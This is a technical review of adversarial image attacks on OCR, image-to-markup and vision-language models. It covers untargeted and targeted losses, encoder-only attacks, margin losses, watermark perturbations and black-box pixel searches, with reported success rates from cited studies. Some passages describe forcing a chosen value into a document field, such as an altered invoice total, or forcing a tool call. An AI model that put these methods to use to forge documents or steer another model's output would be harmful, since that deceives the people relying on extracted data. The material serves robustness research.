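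An attacker rarely has the correct markup for a real document, but can use the model's output on the clean image as y instead. This fits Sun and colleagues' definition of the untargeted goal, which is to make the decoded string as far as possible from the clean transcription.

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, used PGD to raise the internal loss of two general vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. They tested 500 questions about photographs, with budgets from 2/255 to at least 128/255. Llama was less accurate on the clean photographs but lost less accuracy under attack, especially at the larger budgets. Part of its smaller drop may reflect its lower starting accuracy. The scoring was also lenient. An answer counted as correct if it contained a human answer or was contained in one, so a rambling output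 could pass by including the right word.

Neither is an image-to-markup model. James Wei's Berkeley master's thesis, *Adversarial Examples for Visual Decompilers* (May 2017), covers those models. *Skeletonization-Based Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision Language Model's Mathematical Text Recognition* cites it.

### How one wrong token affects the rest

Suppose the model gives each of the ten correct tokens in the running example, `\frac{a-b}{2}`, a probability of 0.97 on the clean image. The table shows three imaginary perturbations, each with its loss under teacher forcing and the text that greedy decoding might produce. Edits are counted in characters, relative to the correct string.

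| Perturbation | Teacher-forced loss | Greedy output | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | `\frac{a-b}{2}` | 0 |
| All ten correct tokens fall to 0.60 | 5.11 | `\frac{a-b}{2}` | 0 |
| `-` falls to 0.40 and `+` rises to 0.55 | 1.19 | `\frac{a+b}{2}` | 1 |
| `\frac` falls to 0.45 and `a` rises to 0.50 as the first token | 1.07 | `a-b` | 10 |

The perturbation with the highest loss does no damage. It lowers the probability of every correct token to 0.60, but each is still the most probable token at its step, so greedy decoding produces the same output. An attacker who kept the image with the highest loss would therefore miss the most damaging perturbation, which has the lowest loss.

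The teacher-forced calculation is exact only up to and including the first wrong token. Later terms are computed for a string that the model is no longer writing. In the last row, this applies to nine of the ten terms.

How far an error spreads depends on how the decoder can continue from the new prefix. After `\frac{a+`, the decoder will probably continue correctly, because the image still shows a b next and a b is as common after a plus as after a minus. After `a`, the decoder can no longer open the fraction with `\frac`. A model trained on many formulas containing `\over` might still recover completely by continuing with `-b \over 2`, but one trained only on normalised formulas would have no familiar way to reach the denominator.

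If the summed loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, greedy decoding must return the correct output y. Each term in the sum is then also below ln 2, so each correct token has a probability above one half and no other token can beat it. The attacker has to push the loss past 0.69 to change the output, but beyond that point the size of the loss is a poor measure of the damage.

The gradient also gives more weight to tokens that are already wrong. The decoder gives each token a raw score before it computes probabilities, and the derivative of −log pᵢ with respect to the correct token's score is −(1 − pᵢ). A correct token with probability 0.97 therefore has a weight of only 0.03, while one that the attack has already pushed down to 0.01 has a weight of 0.99. Lowering that probability further, from 0.01 to 0.0001, adds 4.6 to the loss without changing a character. The search can therefore work mostly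 on a token that is already wrong while the others stay correct.

As a simple precaution, the attacker can decode freely every few steps and keep the image whose text has the highest task loss. This takes little compute for a formula, but for a page of several thousand tokens each check requires a full transcription, which takes too much compute to repeat at every step.

A successful untargeted attack may cause damage that is easy to notice. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) reports that small perturbations to images of ordinary prose typically make a text recogniser reject the input or return meaningless output. It argues that replacing one well-chosen word with its antonym can do more harm. An attacker who wants a specific change, such as an antonym or a plus in place of a minus, needs a targeted loss.

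### Bringing the task loss back

*Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) proposes a loss that includes the task loss and still has a gradient. The paper tests it on human poses, street scenes and speech, not image-to-markup, but the loss applies to any model that scores candidate outputs.

Let g(x, y) be the model's score for output y on input x, and let ŷ be the output with the highest score, which is the model's prediction. For a markup model, the score can be the log-probability of the whole string. The gap between the correct output and the prediction is

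Δ = g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ)

It is zero if the prediction is correct and negative if a wrong output has a higher score. The task loss ℓ(ŷ, y) depends only on the two strings, so small changes to the pixels don't move it. The gap does move, because the scores are smooth functions of the pixels. Houdini therefore multiplies the task loss by a probability that depends on the gap. With γ drawn from a standard normal distribution and Φ for that distribution's cumulative probability,

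ℓ_H = P(γ > Δ) · ℓ(ŷ, y) = Φ(−Δ) · ℓ(ŷ, y)

The derivative of Φ(−Δ) with respect to Δ is −e^(−Δ²/2) / √(2π), so the chain rule gives

∇ₓ ℓ_H = (1/√(2π)) · e^(−Δ²/2) · ℓ(ŷ, y) · [ ∇ₓ g(x, ŷ) − ∇ₓ g(x, y) ]

A step along this gradient raises the score of the wrong output and lowers the score of the right one.

For example, suppose a perturbation has already made the model read the minus in the formula as a plus. One of the five printed symbols (a, the sign, b, the fraction bar and 2) is now wrong, so the task loss is 0.2 if it is defined as the share of wrong symbols. If the gap is −1, the wrong string is about 2.7 times as probable as the right one, and the Houdini loss is Φ(1) × 0.2 = 0.841 × 0.2, or about 0.17. At a gap of −3 it would be 0.1997. The Houdini loss never exceeds the task loss and approaches it as the wrong string becomes more probable relative to the right one, which is why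 Cisse and colleagues consider it a good stand-in.

The formula fails at the start of most attacks, when the model still transcribes the image correctly. Because ŷ and y are then the same string, the task loss is zero, the two gradients in the brackets cancel, and both ℓ_H and its gradient vanish. Cisse and colleagues avoid this by replacing ŷ with a different output, such as the one with the second-highest score. For poses, they used the best-scoring location far enough from the true joint to count as an error. For speech, they used the phrase "Forty Two" for every recording.

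For a markup model, beam search could supply the alternatives. The runner-up might be the harmless `{a-b \over 2}`, but its task loss would be zero if the loss compares rendered images, so the attacker could move on to the next candidate.

The score gap Δ can also cause numerical problems with long strings. Cisse and colleagues expect Δ to be small, so that the factor e^(−Δ²/2) stays close to 1, but the log-probabilities of a full page and an unrelated phrase can differ by hundreds. At a gap of just 40, the factor is e^(−800), which rounds to zero even in double precision. The attacker would have to rescale the scores or drop the factor.

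Dropping it often changes nothing, and the task loss itself affects the search less than one might expect from the formula. For a given image and alternative string, everything in front of the brackets is a single positive number. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient discards that number, so task losses of 0.2 and 0.9 lead to the same perturbation. The task loss then matters only if the attacker uses it to choose the alternative, or if the output has several parts with separate scores, such as the joints of a body.

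The pose experiment used 3,000 images and a network that locates a person's joints. The metric was the share of joints placed within half a head's length of their true position. Cisse and colleagues compared Houdini with an attack on the network's training loss, the mean squared error:

- To cut the share of correct joints to 50%, Houdini needed a root-mean-square pixel change of 0.0037, against 0.0048 for the training loss.
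- After both attacks had converged or reached 300 iterations, the changes were 0.0048 and 0.0093.
- Houdini could bring the share of correct joints to zero in about 100 iterations. The training loss did not reach a similar level of success in 300.

The wrong poses still looked plausible, with left and right limbs swapped or joints combined from several people. So an untargeted attack can produce natural-looking mistakes, at least in this task. In the street-scene experiment, Houdini halved the accuracy measure with a perturbation about 30% smaller than the one needed when attacking with the training loss.

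For speech, the team used 2,620 test clips to attack a recogniser with a word error rate of 12% on clean recordings. At the smallest perturbation budget, Houdini caused a word error rate 2.3 times as high as an attack on the training loss did, and a character error rate 1.8 times as high. In a separate test of 100 attacked clips, about 100 listeners could distinguish 53.73% of them from the originals, compared with 50% by guessing.

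These are large improvements, but they don't show that the task loss caused them. The speech attack used an l-infinity budget, and the paper's update for that budget is a sign step. If the team used that update, both attacks pushed the model away from the correct transcript, and the only difference was that Houdini also pushed it towards "Forty Two". The speech results also don't show how errors spread along a string, because this kind of recogniser doesn't feed the characters it has written back into its next prediction.

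### Attacking the encoder alone

An attacker can also ignore the text and attack only the encoder. Write f_V(x) for the features it computes from image x. Mei and colleagues minimise their cosine similarity to the clean features:

min cos( f_V(x + δ), f_V(x) ), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

This method requires no correct answer, prompt or access to the language model that writes the output. The search has to start from a slightly altered image because the similarity is at its maximum of 1 at δ = 0, so the gradient there is zero.

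Mei and colleagues tested the attack on OpenFlamingo-9B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, using 100 steps on 500 images. These models get their features from CLIP, a widely reused image encoder. The average CIDEr score, which measures agreement with captions that people wrote, fell from 104.8 to 9.8 at a budget of 2/255 and to 5.8 at 4/255. On TextVQA, which asks about text visible in photographs and is the closest of their tests to reading a page, average accuracy fell from 33.3% to 8.1% at 4/255.

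The attack's strength depended heavily on which image vectors it targeted and how it measured the distance between them. CLIP produces one summary vector for the whole image and one for each small patch, and the language model normally reads the patch vectors. On the smaller LLaVA, attacking the summary vector lowered the caption score from 115.5 to 25.5, while attacking the patch vectors lowered it to 7.1. When the patch attack used Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity, the score fell only to 39.6.

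Mei and colleagues also prove that, if a linear layer connects the encoder to the language model and its smallest singular value σ is above zero, moving the features by a distance D moves the language model's input by at least σD. The proof does not guarantee that the output text changes. A large change in the features may leave the text the same, and a small change may be enough to turn a minus into a plus.

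The attack saves time because the encoder is much smaller than the language model. The next table gives Mei and colleagues' results for the smaller LLaVA on the full test sets. They estimated the times for APGD and the ensemble by scaling up from smaller runs. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and the ensemble is a stronger attack through the whole model.

| Attack | Caption score | Hours | TextVQA accuracy | Hours |
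|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 1.3 | 37.1% | 0.4 |
| Whole model, APGD | 13.1 | 25.5 | 8.1% | 22.7 |
| Whole model, ensemble | 3.1 | 41.9 | 0.0% | 37.8 |
| Encoder only, 4/255, 100 steps | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.1% | 6.7 |
| Encoder only, 8/255, 50 steps | 5.5 | 5.3 | 9.4% | 4.1 |

The eightfold saving over the ensemble that the team claims is for the 50-step version, which had twice the budget of the 100-step version. With 100 steps, the saving is about fivefold. The ensemble still did more damage on both tasks and left no correct answers on TextVQA, so an attacker with the resources to use the whole model has reason to do so.

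Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, ran a similar attack on four newer models: Qwen2.5-VL, Granite-Vision, FastVLM and Phi-3.5-Vision. They used 1,000 photographs and 50 steps, and measured the change in the features by mean squared error. Each model described every photograph in one sentence before and after the attack, and a small language model judged whether the two descriptions meant the same thing. With a budget of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, the meaning changed for 93.0% to 99.8% of the photographs.

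The true effect of the attack is probably somewhat smaller than reported. The paper reports no control with random noise of the same size, and a judge may rate two accurate descriptions of the same busy scene as different. Attacking the encoder was much faster than attacking through the whole model. On Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder attack took about 100 seconds per image, while the whole-model attack ran for more than 20 minutes without succeeding.

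This faster approach gives the attacker less control over the output. Zini and colleagues also tried to move the features of each photograph towards those of another, randomly chosen one, so that the model would describe the second photograph. At the same budget, this worked for 41% of the pairs on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. A one-sentence description is also a less exact target than markup, where a single digit can matter. An attacker who looks only at the encoder can't tell which tokens the features will produce, and so can't tell whether a perturbation will change a total, a comma or nothing.

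One perturbation can work on several models that share an encoder. Mei and colleagues found that when the target has a different encoder, success depends heavily on the model used to create the perturbation. At a budget of 16/255, images made to fool ordinary CLIP lowered Qwen-VL's caption score only from 138.5 to 131.2, while images made to fool FARE, a version of CLIP trained to resist such attacks, lowered it to 101.4. On MiniGPT-4, the CLIP images lowered the score from 96.7 to 55.2, and the FARE images lowered it to 8.9. Mei and colleagues suggest that a hardened encoder filters out superficial noise, so the attacker has to find changes that also disturb other encoders.

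All of these encoder attacks were on models that describe photographs or answer questions about them. Image-to-markup models also have an encoder and a decoder, so the method applies to them directly. Its success rates may differ, however, because a transcription depends on fine strokes rather than on the general content that a caption describes.

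## How does a targeted attack force a chosen output?

A targeted attacker must first decide how much of the output to control. Forcing a complete string, inserting one word anywhere, and changing a single field on an otherwise correct page are different optimisation problems, so a high success rate on one is weak evidence about the others.

### Three goals and their objectives

To force an exact string, write the target as t = (t₁, …, tₘ), with the end-of-sequence token as its last element. The attacker solves

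min − Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, x + δ), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

and succeeds only if the decoded text equals t. The sum is the training loss again, also called cross-entropy, with the target in place of the correct answer. Teacher forcing suits this goal better than the untargeted one, because in a targeted attack that works the model writes the target's tokens itself, so the prefixes in the calculation are the real ones. A forced tool call is a goal of this kind, because one misplaced bracket can make a program reject the call.

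A keyword attacker wants a token k to appear anywhere and leaves the rest to the model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, wrote an objective for this in Show-and-Fool, their attack on image captioners. Let zᵢ(v) be the raw score that the decoder gives token v at step i. The attacker minimises

minᵢ [ max zᵢ(v) − zᵢ(k) ], with the maximum over all tokens v other than k

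The bracket measures how far k trails the best other token at step i, and the outer minimum selects the step where k is closest to winning. If the formula is `\frac{a-b}{2}` and the keyword is `+`, that is probably the fourth step, where the minus sign is now. With several keywords, the attacker sums one such term per keyword.

The scores depend on the prefix, which a keyword attacker doesn't know in advance. Chen and colleagues started with the clean caption as the prefix and replaced it with the model's current caption every five iterations. Two keywords can also score well at the same position. If "dog" and "cat" are the two leading candidates for the second word, both have a small loss, but the model can write only one of them there. Chen and colleagues therefore excluded the other keywords from a position once one keyword became the top candidate there.

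To edit one field, the attacker copies the clean output, replaces the tokens in the field and uses the result as the target. Let F be the set of positions in the field. The objective is then

min − Σ log p(tᵢ | …) − λ Σ log p(tⱼ | …), with i in F and j outside it

The first sum pushes the model to output the new value, the second pushes it to keep the rest of the page unchanged, and λ sets the balance between them. With λ at zero, the attack might change a total from 1,250.00 to 7,250.00 but also corrupt the line items above it. An attack should count as successful only if the output contains the new value and is otherwise unchanged. The target keeps any mistakes in the clean output, since the attacker has no reason to correct them.

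### Length and margins

If each token matches the target with probability 0.99, given that all earlier tokens did, a 100-token string matches in full with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the time. A 500-token string does so less than 1% of the time. To force half of all 500-token strings, the attacker would need a per-token probability of about 0.9986.

The calculation is least favourable for an attacker who wants the model to output unrelated text. In a field edit, the model would write nearly all the tokens anyway, so most steps have a probability close to 1. The steps also aren't really independent, because once a decoder has written 50 tokens of an invented paragraph, that context makes the 51st more likely.

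The 0.99 is the share of attacks in which a step comes out as planned, which is different from the probability that the model assigns to the token. Greedy decoding takes the highest score, however narrow its lead. Define the margin at step i as

mᵢ = zᵢ(tᵢ) − max zᵢ(v), with the maximum over all tokens v other than tᵢ

If every margin is positive, greedy decoding must return the target. It writes t₁ at the first step, so the second step starts from the prefix the attacker assumed and writes t₂, and so on until the end token. This works even if the target string has a low probability. If all ten tokens of a formula have a probability of 0.40 and their strongest rivals have 0.39, the whole string has a probability of about 0.0001, yet greedy decoding writes it every time. A service that samples tokens according to their probabilities would write it about once in 10,000 tries. Beam search compares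 the probabilities of longer strings, so it could also return a different string.

Cross-entropy takes no account of this, because it keeps rewarding higher probabilities after a token has taken the lead. Chen and colleagues proposed a loss that stops:

L = Σᵢ max( −κ, −mᵢ )

Once a token leads by more than κ, its term is constant and its gradient is zero, so the search concentrates on tokens that have not reached that margin. Show-and-Fool sets κ to 1 in most experiments. Eight years later, Pintore and colleagues designed a loss for documents that averages, over the target tokens, the gap between the top score and the target token's score. The gap is zero if the target token already leads. Apart from the averaging, this is the Show-and-Fool loss with κ = 0.

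Changing the minus in the formula to a plus shows how cross-entropy and margin loss differ. Suppose that on the clean image the plus has a probability of 0.02, the minus has 0.97, and each of the formula's other nine tokens has 0.97. The cross-entropy of the target is 4.19, of which the plus accounts for 3.91. Now suppose an attack raises the plus to 0.50 and lowers the minus to 0.48. Greedy decoding then outputs the target, and the margin loss with κ = 0 is zero. The cross-entropy is still 0.97, so a search that minimizes it would keep changing the image.

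For a token that is far behind, the two losses have gradients of about the same size. They differ mainly on tokens that already lead, which matters most for a small edit to a long page. Suppose 1,000 unchanged tokens each have a probability of 0.99. Under cross-entropy, each has a weight of 0.01 in the gradient, or 10 in total, while the one digit the attacker wants to change has a weight of at most 1. The imbalance is smaller in practice because the tokens' effects on the pixels partly cancel. The margin loss is zero for all 1,000 tokens, but with κ = 0 it stays at zero even when one of them comes close to losing its lead. A positive κ makes the loss rise before a token loses its lead and leaves some room for disturbances such as JPEG compression.

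### Forcing captions

The first experiments with these objectives used captioners, which describe a photograph in one sentence. Captioners had the same main parts as the early formula readers, a convolutional encoder and a recurrent decoder, though they don't produce markup. Chen and colleagues attacked Show-and-Tell, a captioner from Google, using 1,000 photographs. They minimised the loss plus the squared l2 norm of the perturbation, with no fixed limit on its size, and searched for a weighting of the two terms that succeeded with a small change. The model produced the exact target caption for 95.8% of the photographs. When the target was one, two or three keywords instead, the caption included them for 97.1%, 97.5% and 96.0% of the photographs respectively.

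These targets were easier than arbitrary sentences. Each exact target was a caption that Show-and-Tell had produced for another photograph, because a captioner trained without passive sentences can't be expected to write one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) tried unusual sentence styles on three captioners in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*. In their few examples, only one captioner produced a passive sentence and none produced a relative clause. Markup models probably have the same limit, so an attacker who wants a plus sign from a model trained on normalised LaTeX should target `\frac{a+b}{2}` rather than `{a+b \over 2}`.

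Chen and colleagues also tested whether an attack on the encoder alone could steer the caption. Two standard attacks made the encoder, used as a classifier, return the chosen label for all 800 images. But the caption mentioned that label, or a broader category containing it, for only 22.4% of the images under one attack and 34.5% under the other. Zini and colleagues later had similar trouble steering vision-language models through the encoder.

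Xu and colleagues added blanks to the target. The attacker fixes the words at certain positions, O, and leaves the other positions open. If h stands for any way of filling the open positions, the objective is

max log Σₕ p(t_O, h | x + δ) − λ‖δ‖₂²

There are far too many ways to fill the blanks to sum over them all. One method, based on expectation maximisation, alternates between two steps. It estimates the model's three most likely words for each blank, then changes the image to make the fixed words more probable given those estimates. The other method, a structural support vector machine, fills the blanks with a single best guess, finds the highest-scoring alternative caption, and changes the image so that the target scores higher.

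The table gives the success rates on Show-Attend-and-Tell, a captioner with attention, for 5,000 target captions.

| Words left open | Expectation maximisation | Structural support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 98.1% |
| 1 | 91.5% | 91.3% |
| 2 | 75.9% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 56.0% | 75.3% |

Success falls when the attacker fixes fewer words of the caption. Any image that produces the full caption also satisfies every version of it with blanks, so the drop must come from a worse search rather than from greater resistance in the model. Xu and colleagues explain that uncertainty about an open word affects the fixed words after it. In these tests, an attacker would have succeeded more often by filling the blanks with the original caption's words and forcing the whole sentence. For a field edit, an attacker therefore has reason to keep the rest of the clean page in the target, even if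 they don't care what happens to it.

The size of the perturbation allowed matters more than the choice of method. When Xu and colleagues raised the penalty λ on perturbation size, the success rate of expectation maximisation on full captions fell from 99.3% to 94.0%, 41.3% and 1.2%, while the average l2 norm of the perturbation fell from 4.28 to 1.69, 0.75 and 0.27. A targeted success rate therefore means little unless the perturbation size is reported with it.

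The captioner's design also had a large effect. On Show-and-Tell, the two methods forced only 44% and 49% of full captions, and later words were harder to force. Show-and-Tell feeds the image features to the decoder only at the start, while Show-Attend-and-Tell supplies them at every step. The formula reader of Deng and colleagues also uses the image at every step, so in this respect it resembles the captioner that was easier to control.

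Attacks that force an exact output do not transfer well between models. Chen and colleagues tested Show-Attend-and-Tell on images that had made Show-and-Tell produce a chosen caption. The perturbations had an average l2 norm of about 22, roughly ten times that in the main experiment, and the new captions had a BLEU-4 score of 0.245 against the target. The two models' captions for the same clean photograph score 0.352 against each other, so the new captions kept much of the target's meaning. That would be enough to make a model describe a bathroom as a surfer, but not to change one digit reliably.

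Vision-language models have since become the standard for captioning. Attacks on them still use the margin loss, but the treatment of open words as latent variables has had less influence. Pintore and colleagues, for example, specify every token of each answer.

### Editing words in recognised text

Text recognisers are closer to image-to-markup models, because they transcribe what is on the image, but they output plain text. In 2020 another group, Xu, Chen and colleagues, in *What Machines See Is Not What They Get*, attacked five recognisers that read single words cropped from photographs. Two of them write one character at a time with attention, as a markup decoder does. The other three use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), in which the network predicts a character or a blank for each slice of the image, then merges repeated characters and drops the blanks. Many different paths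 through the slices spell the same word, so the attacker minimises

− log Σ p(π | x + δ), over all paths π that spell the target

The targets differed from the correct word by two substituted characters. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time against every recogniser on all nine test sets, usually in fewer than 50 steps. On one set, editing two characters instead of one barely changed the success rates, but it raised the average number of steps for TRBA, one of the attention models, from 42 to 72.

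The team also submitted 800 attacked images to Baidu's commercial reader and reported targeted success rates of 27% and 25%, depending on which recogniser they used to make the images. The paper gives no error rate for Baidu's reader on the clean images, so some of these successes may be ordinary misreadings.

*FAWA* (Chen, Sun and Xu, also 2020) uses a watermark to hide the grey haze that a perturbation leaves on white paper. The attack runs an ordinary attack to find the area that needs the most change, places a watermark over that area, and then optimises only the pixels inside the watermark, with a budget of 0.2 of the brightness range, or 51 grey levels. The team tested the attack on Calamari-OCR, an open-source CTC recogniser, using rendered images of words, sentences and paragraphs. They replaced, inserted or deleted letters and swapped whole words. The rest of the text had to stay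 the same, so these were field edits in plain text, and all of them succeeded.

The longer texts were no harder to edit. Replacing a word in a paragraph took an average of 57 to 98 steps, depending on the font, compared with 51 to 160 steps for an image of a single word. This supports the expectation that tokens the model would write anyway add little to the attacker's work. In a markup decoder, however, a wrong letter can disturb the letters after it, which can't happen in a CTC recogniser.

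When the team moved the watermark about ten pixels away from the letter they wanted to change, the success rate fell to between 36% and 45% for four fonts and to 83% for Courier, the thinnest. An unoptimised watermark cut the share of texts that Calamari-OCR read correctly from 100% to 7% for Courier and to between 53% and 77% for the other fonts. Errors were therefore easy to cause on this recogniser, but choosing a specific error required optimisation. When the team optimised the watermark to produce the correct text instead, accuracy on watermarked pages returned to 100%.

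Han and colleagues later used watermarks against document question-answering models and MinerU2.5. *Generative Adversarial Examples for Sequential Text Recognition Models with Artistic Text Style* (Liu, Cao and Zhang, 2022) hides the perturbation in decorative lettering instead. In one example, a recogniser got every digit wrong, reading 146535 as 521393. The reported success rates are up to 100%, but the method redraws the text in an ornamental style that would look odd on an invoice.

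Transformers have replaced many of these older recognisers. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, Beerens and Higham (2023) made one of them, TrOCR, read a sentence as "A robot may now injure a human being", which differs by one letter from Asimov's first law of robotics. In their measured tests, they tried to make TrOCR output the tenth most likely token at a single position. They succeeded about 25% of the time with perturbations similar in size to those of their untargeted attack. This rate is well below those for the older recognisers, but the target tokens and perturbation sizes differed, so it doesn't show that transformers are harder to control.

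### Forcing answers about documents

Pintore and colleagues applied targeted attacks to whole pages, using Pix2Struct and Donut as the target models. These models answer questions about a document in a few words rather than transcribing the page, so the results show how easily an attacker can control a short string that depends on a large image.

In the threat model, the attacker knows the model's weights, its image processing and the exact question, such as the fixed prompt of a system that extracts payment details. The attacker can change the pixels of one document but not the question. The attacker forges the document before anyone uploads it, so encryption and integrity checks protect the forged file as they would a genuine one. Donut receives the question as text. Pix2Struct draws it onto the image as a header, which the attacker can't access, so the perturbation excludes that strip.

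Within these limits, the attack runs PGD on the loss of the target answer. The team used cross-entropy for Pix2Struct and the margin loss for Donut, where cross-entropy had stalled. They say the margin loss raised success rates significantly, but they don't report results for both losses on the same model, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The team rounded to whole grey levels after every step, which is especially useful with greedy decoding. An attack that stops as soon as the target scores highest may leave a very small margin, and rounding the finished image could reverse it. If the attacker rounds during the search, the next step can correct this.

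The team perturbed either the full page or only a square patch in the bottom right corner, with sides 15% as long as the page's shorter side. The patch covers at most 2.25% of the page, so they allowed much larger changes inside it. The table gives the results for attacks meant to force one chosen answer to one question.

| Model | Area changed | Budget in grey levels | Steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
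| Pix2Struct | full page | 8 | 20 | nearly 100% |
| Pix2Struct | patch | 96 | 25 | almost 100% |
| Donut | full page | 32 | 100 | just under 80% |
| Donut | patch | 96 | 100 | below 20% |

Donut resisted better than Pix2Struct, even though the attacker had four times the budget and five times as many steps on the full page. The team tested only one budget per setting, so the results don't show how much budget an attack on Donut needs to match the success rate on Pix2Struct, or whether Pix2Struct would also fail at 4 grey levels. The patch results show that the attacker doesn't always have to touch the printed answer. On Pix2Struct, changing pixels in a corner was enough to control what the model wrote about the rest of the invoice. In the watermark attacks on Calamari-OCR, by contrast, moving the perturbation by ten pixels often made the attack fail.

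Controlling several answers with one image was much harder. The attacker adds up the losses for all the chosen questions,

min Σⱼ L(x + δ, qⱼ, tⱼ)

where qⱼ is a question and tⱼ its target answer, and succeeds only if every answer matches. For Pix2Struct, the success rate fell gradually as the number of questions rose from one to five. For Donut, it was already close to zero with two. If the two answers were independent and each had an 80% chance, both would match 64% of the time, so the targets must be getting in each other's way. Part of the fall may come from the phrases themselves. The single-answer attack always used "No Answer", and each further question added a new phrase, up to "I won't tell you" for the fifth. Some of these may simply be harder to force.

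Pintore and colleagues report that answers to questions the attack did not target stayed close to the reference. An attacker needs this to change one value without drawing attention to the document. The comparable test would be stricter for a model that transcribes whole pages, because one transcription contains all the fields and a reviewer could see any stray change beside the forged one.

Donut's result also suggests that long targets would be difficult. If "No Answer" takes three tokens, including the end token, an 80% success rate corresponds to about 93% per token. At that rate, an attack would produce a complete 100-token string about once in 1,700 attempts. This is a crude extrapolation from one short phrase, and a longer search or a larger budget could change it. Sun and colleagues did fail to make DeepSeek-OCR output text they had chosen, but they had no gradients and saw only the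 decoded text.

The team also ran an untargeted attack, which they call denial of answer. It raises the loss of the correct answers with a single step of 2 grey levels on the full page. They report high success rates for one question and lower rates when several answers all had to be wrong. These rates are hard to interpret because an answer counts as a success if it differs from the reference in any way, and the clean models already made many errors. They scored only 51% (Pix2Struct) and 41% (Donut) on a measure that gives full marks to exact answers and partial credit to near misses. At least 49% and 59% of the clean answers would therefore have counted as successes, unless the team removed those questions first. The targeted results don't have this problem, because an unattacked model is unlikely to answer "No Answer" to a question about an invoice.

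Pintore and colleagues found that a perturbation made from several questions hardly changed the answers to other questions about the same page, though they had thought it might spoil those too. An attacker who doesn't know the question therefore can't count on this method, even just to cause errors. This obstacle may be smaller for transcription, because a page reader often runs with one fixed instruction, such as a request for Markdown, and the popular models publish theirs. Pintore and colleagues suggest averaging the attack over different wordings of the same question, but they left testing this for future work.

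## Can an attacker succeed by seeing only the output text?

Most of the attacks described so far need the model's weights, but a customer using a page reader through a web service sees only the Markdown, LaTeX or JSON it returns. Researchers have tried string-only attacks, which use only this text, on two image-to-markup models, the formula reader pix2tex and the page reader DeepSeek-OCR. Altering about 20 pixels changed pix2tex's output almost every time. The attack on DeepSeek-OCR failed on all nine pages of the formal test, by its designers' own criterion.

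### A distance in place of a score

An attacker without the model's weights can't compute its gradient directly. Some image classifiers return a confidence score with each label, so an attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the image and measuring how the score changes. A page reader that returns only text gives no score. Other attacks on classifiers need only the label. They start from an image that is already misclassified and move it towards the original while staying on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Sun and colleagues, who attacked DeepSeek-OCR, argue that even a label alone is richer feedback than a transcription, because it comes from a known, finite list. With transcriptions, the attacker has to decide which outputs count as wrong before there is a boundary to follow.

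The attacker usually submits an altered image, measures the distance between the returned text and a reference string, and uses that distance in place of the score the model doesn't return. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to increase the distance from the output for the unaltered image, while in a targeted attack, the attacker tries to reduce the distance to the desired text.

Sun and colleagues use the matching-block ratio ρ from their success criterion. The algorithm finds the longest run of characters that both strings share, then repeats the search to the left and right of it. For `\frac{a-b}{2}` and `\frac{a+b}{2}`, the matching blocks are `\frac{a` and `b}{2}`, which total 12 characters, so ρ is 2 × 12/26, or 0.92. For `\frac{a-b}{2}` and `{a-b \over 2}`, which render as the same fraction, the blocks are `{a-b` and `2}`, and ρ is 12/26, or 0.46. A search guided by ρ therefore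 rewards a harmless change of style seven times as much as a wrong sign, measured by how far ρ falls below 1.

The distance also gives no information until a token changes. If a perturbation lowers the probability of the minus sign from 0.97 to 0.55, the text stays the same, so the attacker can't tell that the attack is close to succeeding. The decoder's knowledge of language may make this worse, because it can restore a familiar word from damaged letters. DeepSeek-OCR seems to rely heavily on that knowledge. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) reports that, without any attack, the model's precision fell to 19.84% in a high-compression mode when the pages contained random letters instead of words.

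The output text can also change when the image doesn't. *MAA* (2025), a study of attacks on vision-language models, notes that large models give different responses to the same input at different times. An attacker who compares the outputs for two nearly identical images may therefore be measuring the model's randomness.

Speech researchers faced the same restriction earlier. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) studies recognisers that return only the final transcription, and notes that providers can easily hide confidence scores because ordinary customers may have no use for them. According to *ALIF* (2024), the 2021 attack was the first to succeed on commercial recognisers under this restriction, but its cost was high. *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition* (2022) likewise reports that black-box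 attacks often need a huge number of queries, and proposes a method that needs significantly fewer.

### Altering a few pixels of a formula

In *Skeletonization-Based Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision Language Model's Mathematical Text Recognition*, Yoshida, Namura and colleagues attacked pix2tex with a method inspired by the one-pixel attack on image classifiers. Their method changes a few pixels, searching for the positions where the changes do the most damage.

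Most of a formula image is blank paper, so the team narrowed the search area. They found the box around each character and thinned the strokes inside it to lines one pixel wide, which is called skeletonisation. They then listed the remaining pixels row by row, so that a single number identifies each position. Their images were 50 pixels high. If one is 400 pixels wide and its skeleton has 600 pixels, there are about 10⁵² ways to choose 15 pixels from the whole image and about 10²⁹ from the skeleton.

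The search begins by altering 15, 20 or 25 pixels at random positions on the skeleton. It submits the image to pix2tex and computes the cosine similarity between the TF-IDF vectors of the new LaTeX and the clean LaTeX. An optimiser then proposes other positions, and the attack keeps an image whenever its similarity is the lowest so far. The method never uses pix2tex's weights.

The team made 40 new formula images for the test because ChatGPT, which they also planned to attack, might have been trained on the public collections. The table gives the averages for 15, 20 and 25 altered pixels.

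| Area searched | Similarity to clean output | Images whose similarity fell below 1 | Identical characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.91, 0.90, 0.92 | 83%, 83%, 80% | 56%, 53%, 52% |
| Character boxes | 0.80, 0.77, 0.74 | 88%, 98%, 98% | 41%, 43%, 55% |
| Skeleton | 0.81, 0.82, 0.80 | 95%, 98%, 98% | 38%, 31%, 30% |

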